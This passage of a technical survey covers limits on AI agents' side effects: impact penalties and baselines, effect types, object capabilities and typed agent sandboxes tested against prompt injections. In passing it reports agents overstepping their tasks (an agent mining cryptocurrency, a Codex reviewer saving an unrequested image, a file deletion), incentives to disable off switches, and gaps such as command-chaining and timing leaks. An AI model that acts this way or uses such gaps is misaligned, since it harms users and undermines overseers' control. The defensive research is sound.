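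| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leave damage to happen once it has become the default |

To show the problem with measuring side effects against the starting state, Krakovna and colleagues invented a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the restaurant can never return to its starting state, so the agent receives a penalty for something it didn't do. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

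The image converter's state comparison also used a starting-state baseline, so it listed routine changes to clocks, logs and the like. A tester could get an inaction baseline by leaving an identical machine idle for the same length of time and then comparing the two machines.

The inaction baseline removes the reason to take the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the agent's task is to lift a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt so that it breaks.

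The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. However, a simple comparison at each step misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. Researchers account for delayed effects by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing more, both with and without its latest action.

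This simulation doesn't solve every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The inaction baseline does provide an incentive, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

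### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of difference is based on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking more.

Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent can no longer reach:

*d*<sub>RR</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*; *s*′<sub>*t*</sub>) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*s*∈*S*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′<sub>*t*</sub>; *s*) − *R*(*s<sub>t</sub>*; *s*), 0)

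*S* is the set of all states, |*S*| is the number of states, and *R*(*x*; *y*) is the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. The formula calculates how much less reachable each state is from the current state *s<sub>t</sub>* than from the baseline *s*′<sub>*t*</sub>, then averages these losses. It does not count gains in reachability, because of the "max".

The reachability of *y* from *x* is the average of γ<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from *x* to *y*. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. In the undiscounted version, γ is 1, so distance doesn't matter, and in a deterministic environment each state is either reachable (1) or unreachable (0).

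Suppose the room has 10 possible states, all reachable at the start, and breaking the vase makes 4 of them unreachable. The undiscounted penalty is then

(4 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 0.4

If going round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.1 and makes no state unreachable, then at β = 1 the robot loses 0.1 by going round and 0.4 by breaking the vase, so it goes round. If β were below 0.25, it would lose less by breaking the vase.

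The measure counts states rather than vases, so, oddly, each additional broken vase adds a smaller penalty than the last. With 100 vases that can each be whole or broken, breaking the first puts half of all combinations out of reach and adds a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that developers could give more weight to the states people care about, and learn these weights from human feedback.

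### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires an estimate for every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny worlds. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)|

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

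*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Each *i* is an auxiliary goal with its own reward function. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal *i*, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Scale(*s*) is the sum of the values *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ serves the same purpose as β.

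Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. If breaking the vase lowers these values to 6 and 9, the penalty is 4 + 1 = 5. The scale is 10 + 10 = 20, so the robot loses (5/20)λ = 0.25λ.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will often stay able to pursue the goal its developers should have specified.

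AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent will soon be switched off unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch lets it pursue almost any goal better, so a measure that counts only losses would not discourage it. But penalising gains may also discourage useful changes, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes.

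### Results in gridworlds

The first experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with several measures of difference, tried eight weights for each combination and kept the best one. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. These are the results for discounted relative reachability:

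| Task | Undesired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the sushi restaurant | Takes the customer's dish off the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescue a vase from a belt | Puts the vase back after collecting the reward | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Push a box out of the way | Pushes it into a corner from which it can't be moved | Passes | Passes | Passes |

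In the restaurant and vase tasks, a badly designed penalty was worse than none. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, while the failing penalties in the table scored 0. Only the box task needed a penalty, since the agent without one scored 0 there. The simpler measure, whether the agent can return to the baseline, also scored 0 on this task with every baseline, because it gave the same maximum penalty for pushing the box in any direction.

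In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing the rescue of a vase, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Gridworlds passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | 3 |
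| AUP, inaction baseline | 4 |
| AUP, counting only losses | 4 |
| AUP, as proposed | 5 |

The comparison is better evidence about the baseline and the treatment of gains than about the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five gridworlds too if it used AUP's baseline and treatment of gains. The full version of AUP also simulated the future with a perfect model of each gridworld. A version without that model passed four but interfered with the off switch in the fifth.

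The penalty's weight, λ, also mattered. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could pursue no other goal afterwards and incurred the full penalty of λ. Finishing the task was therefore worth 1 − λ, and when λ was above 1 the agent never finished.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for removing red patterns or building new ones in marked places. Fragile green patterns carry no points, but the benchmark measures how much the agent disrupts them. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow growth.

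The agents received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. When the task was to remove patterns from a board without spawners, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the disruption of green patterns from 27% to 19% of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 76% to 70%. With spawners, a weight of 0.5 reduced green disruption from 28% to 23% but increased the disruption of yellow patterns from 9% to 91%. The agent was destroying new growth to keep the board as it had been, the same mistake as taking the customer's sushi. It also spent an average of 988 steps on each level instead of 131.

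*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen it to mean anything. The agent spent another million steps learning to increase the number before training with the penalty began.

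| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The starting-state penalty reduced side effects more than AUP did on two of the three boards without spawners (removing patterns and building among more green cells). On boards with spawners, agents with that penalty usually earned no reward.

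The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Agents trained on a larger variety of levels tended to cause more side effects, though still fewer than agents without the penalty. A penalty weight five times the default made the agent more cautious, and larger weights stopped it moving entirely. Because the penalty shapes what the agent learns, the agent can still do damage while it is learning.

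### Criticisms and replies

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) first question the assumption that doing nothing is safe. An agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will crash it. Krakovna and colleagues had acknowledged a related problem in 2018. On a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues responded in 2020 that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that an agent doesn't cause harm that would have happened without it. This may settle who is responsible for the crash, but the penalty still gives the agent no reason to prevent it. An expert could design a safer baseline, such as following the road, but would have to do so for each kind of task.

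A harder dispute concerns when an agent should undo its own effects. Closing the front door is good, while putting the rescued vase back on the belt is bad. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to do either, and the inaction baseline gives it a reason to do both. The 2020 paper tries to separate the two cases with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. For a future task that would take *n* steps from the agent's state and *n*′ steps from the baseline state, the reward in a world without chance is proportional to

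γ<sup>max(*n*, *n*′)</sup>

The agent can't earn more than it would from the baseline state. Any future task that needs the customer's sushi is impossible from that state, so the agent has no reason to take the sushi. It does have a reason to close the door. To stop the agent from undoing its main task, the developer keeps rewarding it for as long as the task stays done.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this undoing may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has an incentive to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

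Their next criticism concerns chaotic worlds, where even a small movement eventually changes the weather. If the penalty counts every such difference, the agent can avoid the penalty only by doing nothing. If the developer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent serious damage. A more capable agent makes this worse because it can predict more of the consequences. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, since even a fairly coarse description can include the weather. The SafeLife results partly answer this criticism, because the Game of Life is also chaotic and AUP reduced side effects there without paralysing the agent, at least at moderate weights.

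The most basic objection to impact penalties is that a large change can be good or harmless. The penalties are based on the assumption that people have already arranged the world roughly as they like it. This is reasonable for an agent working in a tidy living room, but not for one cleaning up after a flood. Lindner and colleagues argue that a good measure of impact needs some idea of which changes are bad. Developers would then have to supply part of the judgement that the penalty was meant to spare them.

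### Very little use in language-model agents

Few researchers have applied these penalties to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, seem to be the only ones in 2025 or 2026 to have adapted AUP's formula directly. Their method doesn't train the agent. It chooses among the actions that the agent proposes, by maximising

*U*(*s*, *a*) − λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|

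*U* is the agent's own score for an action, and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default action. Each *q<sub>i</sub>* is a score from an overseer, which can be a smaller language model. These scores replace the auxiliary goals, so nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve later.

The method also adjusts the weight during use:

λ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = λ<sub>*t*</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> − α)

α is the violation rate the user will tolerate, η is the step size, and ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the last action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. With α and η both at 0.1, a violation raises the weight λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ is stable when one step in ten is a violation.

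Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games that contain ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty and similar concerns. The default action was the option with the fewest violations. The table shows ten runs of one game.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
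| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The violation rates also stayed close to their targets in a test on coding tasks. But the method requires feedback after each step on whether the action was a violation, and because it controls a long-run rate, it is poorly suited to rare disasters. It is also less general than AUP, which can penalise an effect that nobody anticipated, because it can penalise an action only if at least one overseer scores it differently from the default.

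*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of AUP among five separate objectives for an agent that accepts correction from people. The safety objectives take strict priority over the task, so a large task reward can't outweigh them the way it can outweigh the penalty in AUP.

Other methods penalise listed actions instead of change in general. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on command-line tasks and subtracted points for recognisably destructive commands, such as deleting a database. It committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on the outcome. Both completed roughly a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would make a more capable agent complete fewer tasks. In a separate test, a penalty without a reward for success reduced task completion to zero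 in every run, much as the largest AUP weights stopped the agent in SafeLife.

More of the recent work uses reversibility to decide whether an agent may act. *POLAR* (2026) scores how well later actions could reverse a tool call, and gives zero to any call with an external side effect. *CASEL* (2026) uses reversibility to decide which safeguards, such as a sandbox trial or human approval, are available, rather than to scale a penalty. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can undo, and have the agent ask the user before any call in the three classes that are hardest to undo.

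Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of these runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. But all 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data, and the rule would also have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. Given approval fatigue, users might well approve the harmful actions too.

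Their experiments with files reproduced the problem with the starting-state baseline. Restoring a file to its condition before the agent's edit made it match the saved copy exactly, but also erased changes a colleague had made since.

### A secret copy that can be deleted

Suppose an agent does the image converter's job and leaves a copy of each picture in a shared folder. It can delete the copies at any time, so every state that was reachable before is still reachable, and the undiscounted penalty is zero.

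With discounting, the penalty is slightly above zero, because reaching any state without the copy now takes one extra step to delete the file. If γ is 0.99, the reachability of such a state falls from 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> to 0.99<sup>*n*+1</sup>, a loss of at most 0.01. States with the copy have become easier to reach, but the formula doesn't count gains. The penalty is therefore at most 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the vase in the earlier example. If making the copy added 0.1 to the agent's reward, β would have to be at least 10 to deter the agent. At that weight, the penalty for breaking the vase would be 4, and the agent would avoid many useful tasks that involve an irreversible step.

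AUP has much the same weakness if its auxiliary goals are random, because an agent that can delete the file in one step can still pursue almost any goal nearly as well as before. The mining by Alibaba's agent would also be hard to catch this way. The computing time is lost, but the graphics chips are free again as soon as the mining stops.

The leak becomes irreversible once a stranger opens the copied photograph, because deleting the file doesn't make the stranger forget it. Relative reachability would penalise this only if the description of each state included what people outside the system know, and a record of files and settings doesn't include that. AUP could penalise it through an auxiliary goal of keeping the photograph private, but the developer would have to think of that goal beforehand. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises AUP and the future-task method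 for protecting only the agent's own future options. The leak reduces the options of the person in the photograph but not the agent's.

Recent rules for tool calls treat disclosure as a special case. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classifies sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though sending only adds a message to the mailbox. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

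These rules would make an agent ask before sending an email through postmark-mcp, but they would not reveal the hidden Bcc. Waghmare and Sufi's classes describe a call that does what the user requested, and explicitly exclude tools that malfunction.

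## Type systems that declare what code may do

An impact penalty discourages an agent from causing side effects but doesn't prevent them. In some programming languages, the compiler rejects code that might have an effect missing from its declaration. This check happens before the program runs, so nobody has to find a test input that triggers the effect or know where to look for it afterwards.

A type is the kind of value an expression produces, such as a whole number or a piece of text. The compiler for a typed language works out the type of every expression and rejects a program that, for instance, tries to divide text by a number. A function's signature lists the types of its inputs and output, but in most languages it leaves out everything else the function does. An effect type adds the kinds of side effect the function may have.

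*Koka* (Leijen, 2014) describes a language of the same name whose types declare what code may do. In Koka, a function that squares a whole number has the type `int → total int`, where `total` means it has no side effects. If a programmer adds a line that prints the number, the compiler changes the type to `int → io int`, where `io` covers all kinds of input and output.

To get the most from this, the author of the image converter should separate the conversion from the file handling. Suppose that `convert` receives a picture and returns a JPEG, while other code reads and writes the files. In Koka's notation, the function with its hidden copy looks like this:

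```
fun convert(picture : png) : total jpeg
  save_copy(picture, "shared/previews/")   // error: this call has the effect io
  encode_jpeg(picture)
```

The copying line is now a compile-time error, because `save_copy` has the effect `io` and the signature allows no effects. The compiler counts the effects of both branches of an `if`, even if no input would ever select one of them, so a copy triggered only by a secret 128-bit number fails the check just as an unconditional copy does.

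### How the compiler adds up effects

The compiler derives a statement of this form, called a typing judgement, for each expression:

Γ ⊢ *e* : τ ! ε

Γ lists the names that the expression *e* can use, with their types. τ is the type of *e*, and ε is the set of effects *e* may have when it runs. *Effect System*, part of the manual for the language Flix, gives two simple examples in a slightly different notation. The sum `1 + 2` has the type `Int32` and the empty effect set `{}`. A command that prints "Hello World" has the type `Unit`, meaning that it returns nothing useful, and the effect `IO`.

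A function call combines the effects of its parts. Suppose that *f* takes an input of type τ<sub>1</sub>, returns a result of type τ<sub>2</sub> and has the effects ε when it runs. If working out which function *f* is has the effects ε<sub>1</sub>, and working out its input *a* has the effects ε<sub>2</sub>, then

Γ ⊢ *f*(*a*) : τ<sub>2</sub> ! (ε<sub>1</sub> ∪ ε<sub>2</sub> ∪ ε)

A sequence of lines combines its effects in the same way. Here is the original converter, which handles the files itself:

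| Line | Effects of the line | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|
| `picture = read_png(source)` | {read} | {read} |
| `write_jpeg(picture, target)` | {write} | {read, write} |
| `copy_file(source, "shared/previews/")` | {read, write} | {read, write} |

The third line adds no new effects to the total, so a signature that allows reading and writing files would permit the copy. Moving the file handling out of `convert` avoids this. The outer code still has broad permissions, but it is only a few lines long and a person can read it.

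The language could also label each effect with the location it reads or writes. The requested work would then need {read `in`, write `out`}, and the third line would add {write `shared`}, which the signature does not allow.

### From Lucassen and Gifford to Haskell and Koka

Effect types go back to David Gifford's group at MIT. In *Types and Effects* (1987), a doctoral thesis that Gifford supervised, Lucassen proposed languages in which every expression has both a type and an effect.

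Haskell, the best-known language that separates pure code from code with side effects, marks the latter with a type named `IO`. A function that reads a text file returns a value of type `IO String` instead of `String`. Any function that runs it must have an `IO` type too, so a file access deep inside a program shows in the signatures of all the functions that depend on it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) illustrates this with a calculator that has a language model write a Haskell program for each question. If a malicious user asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, the model may well write a program that does both. But the calculator accepts only programs of type `Int`, a whole number, and the deletion makes the program's type `IO Int`, so the compiler rejects it.

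Haskell's `IO` is a single broad category of side effects. Tate and Leijen (2010) also chose broad categories, such as `pure` and `io`, for the system that preceded Koka, because broad categories make signatures easier to read and write. Koka has since added finer ones. A Haskell function from `Int` to `Int` may still crash or run forever. Koka marks possible errors with `exn` and possible endless loops with `div`. Leijen proved that an expression without `exn` in its type never raises an unhandled error, and that one without `div` always finishes. These guarantees cover every input, including those testers wouldn't think to try.

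Koka also ignores changes that nobody outside a function can observe. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers by repeatedly overwriting two private variables still counts as `total`. Some functions, such as `map`, which applies another function to every item in a list, have only the effects of the functions passed to them. The type of `map` shows that it adds no effects of its own, so a version that also contacted a server would not compile.

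### Acting only through references

In most languages, any function can open any file the user can open, just by naming it. The converter's third line works because the text `"shared/previews/"` is enough to reach the folder. In a language with object capabilities, code can act on something only through a reference that other code has given it, and it cannot forge one.

A converter in such a language would receive two references, one for reading the source file and one for writing the target file. It would have no reference to the previews folder, so it could not put a copy there. This solves the problem of coarse categories, because the caller decides exactly which files the function may touch.

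In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of capabilities to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966. Earlier capability languages enforced capabilities only while the program ran. An experimental feature of Scala 3 also records them in types. A function that writes text to a file *f* has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list everything the function can act on. Empty braces mean the function is pure.

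These types also stop a function from keeping a reference for later. Suppose a program opens a folder for one task, and the task's code tries to return a function that reads a secret file from the folder. The returned function's type would include the folder, which the program can't refer to after the task ends, so the compiler rejects the code.

Some systems apply similar limits to code in languages without such types. Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript, by default blocks access to files and the network unless the user grants it:

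```
deno run --allow-read=in --allow-write=out convert.ts
```

A JavaScript converter that Deno runs without write permission for the previews folder can't copy files there. If the code only tries to copy after a certain trigger, Deno blocks the copy when the trigger occurs, even if every earlier test passed. But the permissions apply to the whole program, so a library that only needs to resize pictures gets the same access as the code that saves them.

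WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, is closer to object capabilities. A WebAssembly module can do calculations in its own memory, but it needs functions from its host program for everything else. WASI, WebAssembly's system interface, provides standard versions of these functions. To give a module access to files, the host passes it a reference to a folder, and the module can open only what is inside that folder.

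Odersky and colleagues note that sandboxes of this kind don't control where data goes within the permitted operations. An agent that may read a private file and contact an online language model can send the file's contents to the model using only permitted operations.

### Listing what a package can reach

Most existing software is written in languages without effect types, but tools can infer some of the same information from its source code. Ordinary dependency scanners are little help because they catch only known vulnerabilities (Trail of Bits, *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions*, 2025). Google (2023) introduced Capslock, which follows the calls in a Go package and all its dependencies to find privileged operations, such as network access, and reports the call path to each one.

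A reviewer can then ask whether the package needs those operations. Google gives the example of a data analysis package, which should not normally need the network. The tool can also compare versions of a package and show when an update adds a capability.

Other developers have automated this comparison. git-pkgs provides capcheck, which stores a package's capabilities in a file and fails the build check if a later version has new ones. It needs a separate file for each operating system because a package's code may differ between Linux, macOS and Windows. McClintock and Dethridge announced in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that Google now runs the analysis centrally and publishes the results for Go packages, so users can look them up without installing anything.

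The Go version is the most mature, according to the Capslock Project's *Know what your dependencies can do*, which also mentions a Java version. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes an experimental Rust version that received funding in 2025.

A Capslock report lists what the code could reach but, unlike a declared effect type, does not block anything by itself. The list includes network calls in features that the user never switches on. If a package already uses the network for a good reason, an update that also sends stolen data over the network adds nothing to the list.

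### Confining code that AI agents write

Effect types suit AI agents because many agents already act by writing short programs, and a compiler can check each program before it runs. The usual alternative is to match rules against the text of a command. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code in which it checked only the first of several joined commands, so a forbidden command could run if it followed a permitted one.

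Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, a system in which agents write Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a sealed container, `Classified`. The agent's code can process the contents only with a pure function, which cannot save, print or send them, and the result stays sealed. If the agent prints the container, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only asterisks. A separate trusted model can summarise a secret document, and the summary is sealed too.

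The researchers paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests that asked for secrets openly or deceptively, for a total of 131 trials per model. They ran every trial under both conditions, with the container and with secrets as plain text.

ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, has agents write Haskell. Its main test used a library called LIO, which labels data with its source. Once a program has read a message from an outsider, it can no longer do anything the outsider could not do. In ordinary trials, the models resisted all 105 prompt injections even without these rules, so the researchers simulated the worst case by making any part of the agent that read an injection follow it.

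| System and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with protection | Tasks completed, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 0 of 131 | 83.3% → 99.2% |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | 11 → 0 of 131 | 88.3% → 90.0% |
| ELBA, Opus 4.7 | 310 → 0 of 735 | 71.2% → 47.8% |
| ELBA, Opus 4.8 | 275 → 0 of 735 | 75.8% → 42.4% |
| ELBA, GPT 5.4 | 114 → 0 of 735 | 75.9% → 46.0% |
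| ELBA, Sonnet 5 | 195 → 0 of 735 | 67.2% → 40.0% |

By the 3/*n* rule, no leaks in 131 trials would still be compatible with a leak rate of about 2.3%. The type rule is better evidence for TACIT because it covers every program the compiler accepts, as long as the compiler and TACIT's own library are correct. ELBA's result depends less on types, because they only force the agent's code to go through LIO, which checks the labels while the program runs.

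Compared with unprotected agents, agents using ELBA completed far fewer tasks, as its strict rule blocked many legitimate actions, while agents using TACIT completed more. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet did badly without protection partly because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. In separate tests without attacks, TACIT improved three models' scores on customer service tasks by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, while one model's score on software repairs fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

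*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Scala but lets the agent's code call the agent again. The compiler checks each new piece of code in the context where it will run, and accepts or rejects it as a whole. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. A language that finds the mistake only at run time would already have subtracted the 50.

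Even with LACUNA, 8 of 1,898 prompt injections succeeded across two models. Zhao and colleagues explain that the types limit an agent to the capabilities its task needs, but can't prevent an attacker from persuading it to misuse those capabilities. The agents also completed fewer tasks. On customer service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The researchers describe the results as "on par", which is hard to reconcile with this gap.

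*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new language for agents. One of its motivating cases is a Codex agent that was asked to review some code without changing anything. The agent left the project's files alone but generated an unrelated picture and saved it elsewhere on the machine, so comparing the project before and after would have shown no difference.

In ETAS, each agent's signature lists the operations it may request. The programmer can also specify their order, such as requiring a request for approval before any change to the project. ETAS keeps a record of requests that most effect systems drop. When a programmer tests an agent with a dry run, a piece of code called a handler intercepts each attempt to change a file and doesn't make the change. Most effect systems then remove the change from the agent's type because it never reaches the outside world, so the types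 don't distinguish a reviewer that tries to change files during a dry run from one that never tries. Because ETAS records the request, the compiler can reject the reviewer that tries.

The rule about order does not check whether the person said yes, so the program needs an ordinary `if` for that. Tan and colleagues report that ETAS enforced its rules correctly in every test. The tests were scenarios written in ETAS for this purpose, so they show that the compiler works as designed, but not how often it would stop a real agent.

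### What the types catch in the earlier cases

A compression function only needs to turn some bytes into other bytes, so its type signature can forbid side effects. The compiler then rejects any version that opens a network connection.

The same check accepts the blind copy in postmark-mcp, because the tool's signature has to allow sending email. An object capability can be narrower. If the user's software gave the tool a reference that could send mail only to Ana, the tool could not send a copy to its publisher.

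The agent that deleted `.env.old` while tidying a folder is a similar case. A reference to the whole folder lets it delete all five files. References to only the two rubbish files would have protected the login details in `.env.old`, but somebody would first have had to work out which files were rubbish, and that was the task they had given the agent.

Effect types would not have revealed the backdoor in XZ Utils, even if the library had been written in Koka instead of C. The compiler would have checked the source of the compression function and correctly found no effects. The build script would then have added precompiled machine code, which has no types, to the library. Runtime limits are more useful here. If the library had been a WebAssembly module, the inserted code could not have reached outside the module's own memory or replaced a function in the login service.

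Effect types also fail to catch the converter that reveals where a photograph was taken through the way it encodes the JPEG, because returning a picture is not a side effect. Ruling out this leak requires proofs about the values the code returns and the secrets they could reveal.

### Escape hatches and missing effects

Practical languages let programmers bypass the type system. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` function, for example, can hide a file access inside code that looks pure. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by restricting agents to Safe Haskell, a version of the language without such features. Scala's safe mode similarly forbids type casts that would stop the compiler from tracking a capability, and reflection, which lets a program find and call functions by name while it runs.

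Libraries sometimes need these features for harmless reasons, such as storing earlier results to avoid recalculating them. In Scala, a programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler accepts it as safe without checking. Anyone auditing a program for unrequested effects should therefore start by searching for these marks.

Letting an agent start other programs leaves an even bigger gap. If it is allowed to run `git` or `make`, the compiler can check that it runs nothing else, but not what those commands do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a short list of specific commands and also using an ordinary sandbox.

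Most effect systems also don't track time, energy or memory use. A `total` function can try billions of numbers before returning, so the calculations for mining cryptocurrency would count as pure. The miner would need a network effect to contact other miners and collect its coins, and the compiler could reject that. But the half-second delay that exposed XZ would not appear in any of the types described here. Koka's `div` marks only code that might never finish, so it would not flag code that takes a week.

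An agent could also leak information through running time. It could reveal one bit of a sealed document by making a pure function run slowly if the document contains a certain word, and TACIT does not try to prevent this. Zhou and colleagues suggest that types that track resource use could be added to their system. For now, developers who use LACUNA must limit running time and how often the agent can call itself.

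### The burden on programmers

In *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller observed that Java's checked exceptions were the only effect system to have reached a widely used industrial language. Checked exceptions require a function to declare certain errors it may raise. The authors considered verbose signatures the main obstacle to wider adoption. The problem is worst for functions like `map`, whose effects depend on the functions passed to them.

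If a programmer makes a pure function write to a log file, its signature must also declare a new effect, and so must the signature of every function that calls it, directly or indirectly. The quick fix is to allow `io` everywhere, but then the signatures no longer rule out unwanted I/O.

Newer languages reduce the work of declaring what code may do. Koka's compiler infers most effects, and Scala can pass capabilities to a function without the programmer writing them out at each call. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines, and each of its customer service applications needed a few hundred more to describe the available tools.

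An agent that writes the code also has to satisfy the compiler. With TACIT, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs for the customer service tasks had to be retried at least once. With LACUNA, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for retail tasks, and 89% of those that the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for telecom tasks. The rejected programs did no damage, but the agent made little progress.

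## Proofs that a program does nothing beyond its specification

Unlike effect types, formal verification can rule out the converter that reveals a photograph's location through its choice of JPEG encoding. Programmers write the specification as mathematical statements and prove that the code satisfies them for every input. A proof checker, a program that accepts only valid steps of reasoning, then confirms the proof.

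The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It determines which program runs next and what memory each one can use, so a fault in the kernel can undermine every other protection on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete general-purpose kernel follows its specification.

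### Refinement

A functional test shows that a wanted behaviour occurs for a chosen input. Klein and colleagues proved refinement, which means that every behaviour of the code is one the specification allows. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in a later paper also called *seL4* (2013), write this as

execution(*C*, *s*, *e*) ⊆ execution(*A*, *s*, *e*) for all *s* and *e*

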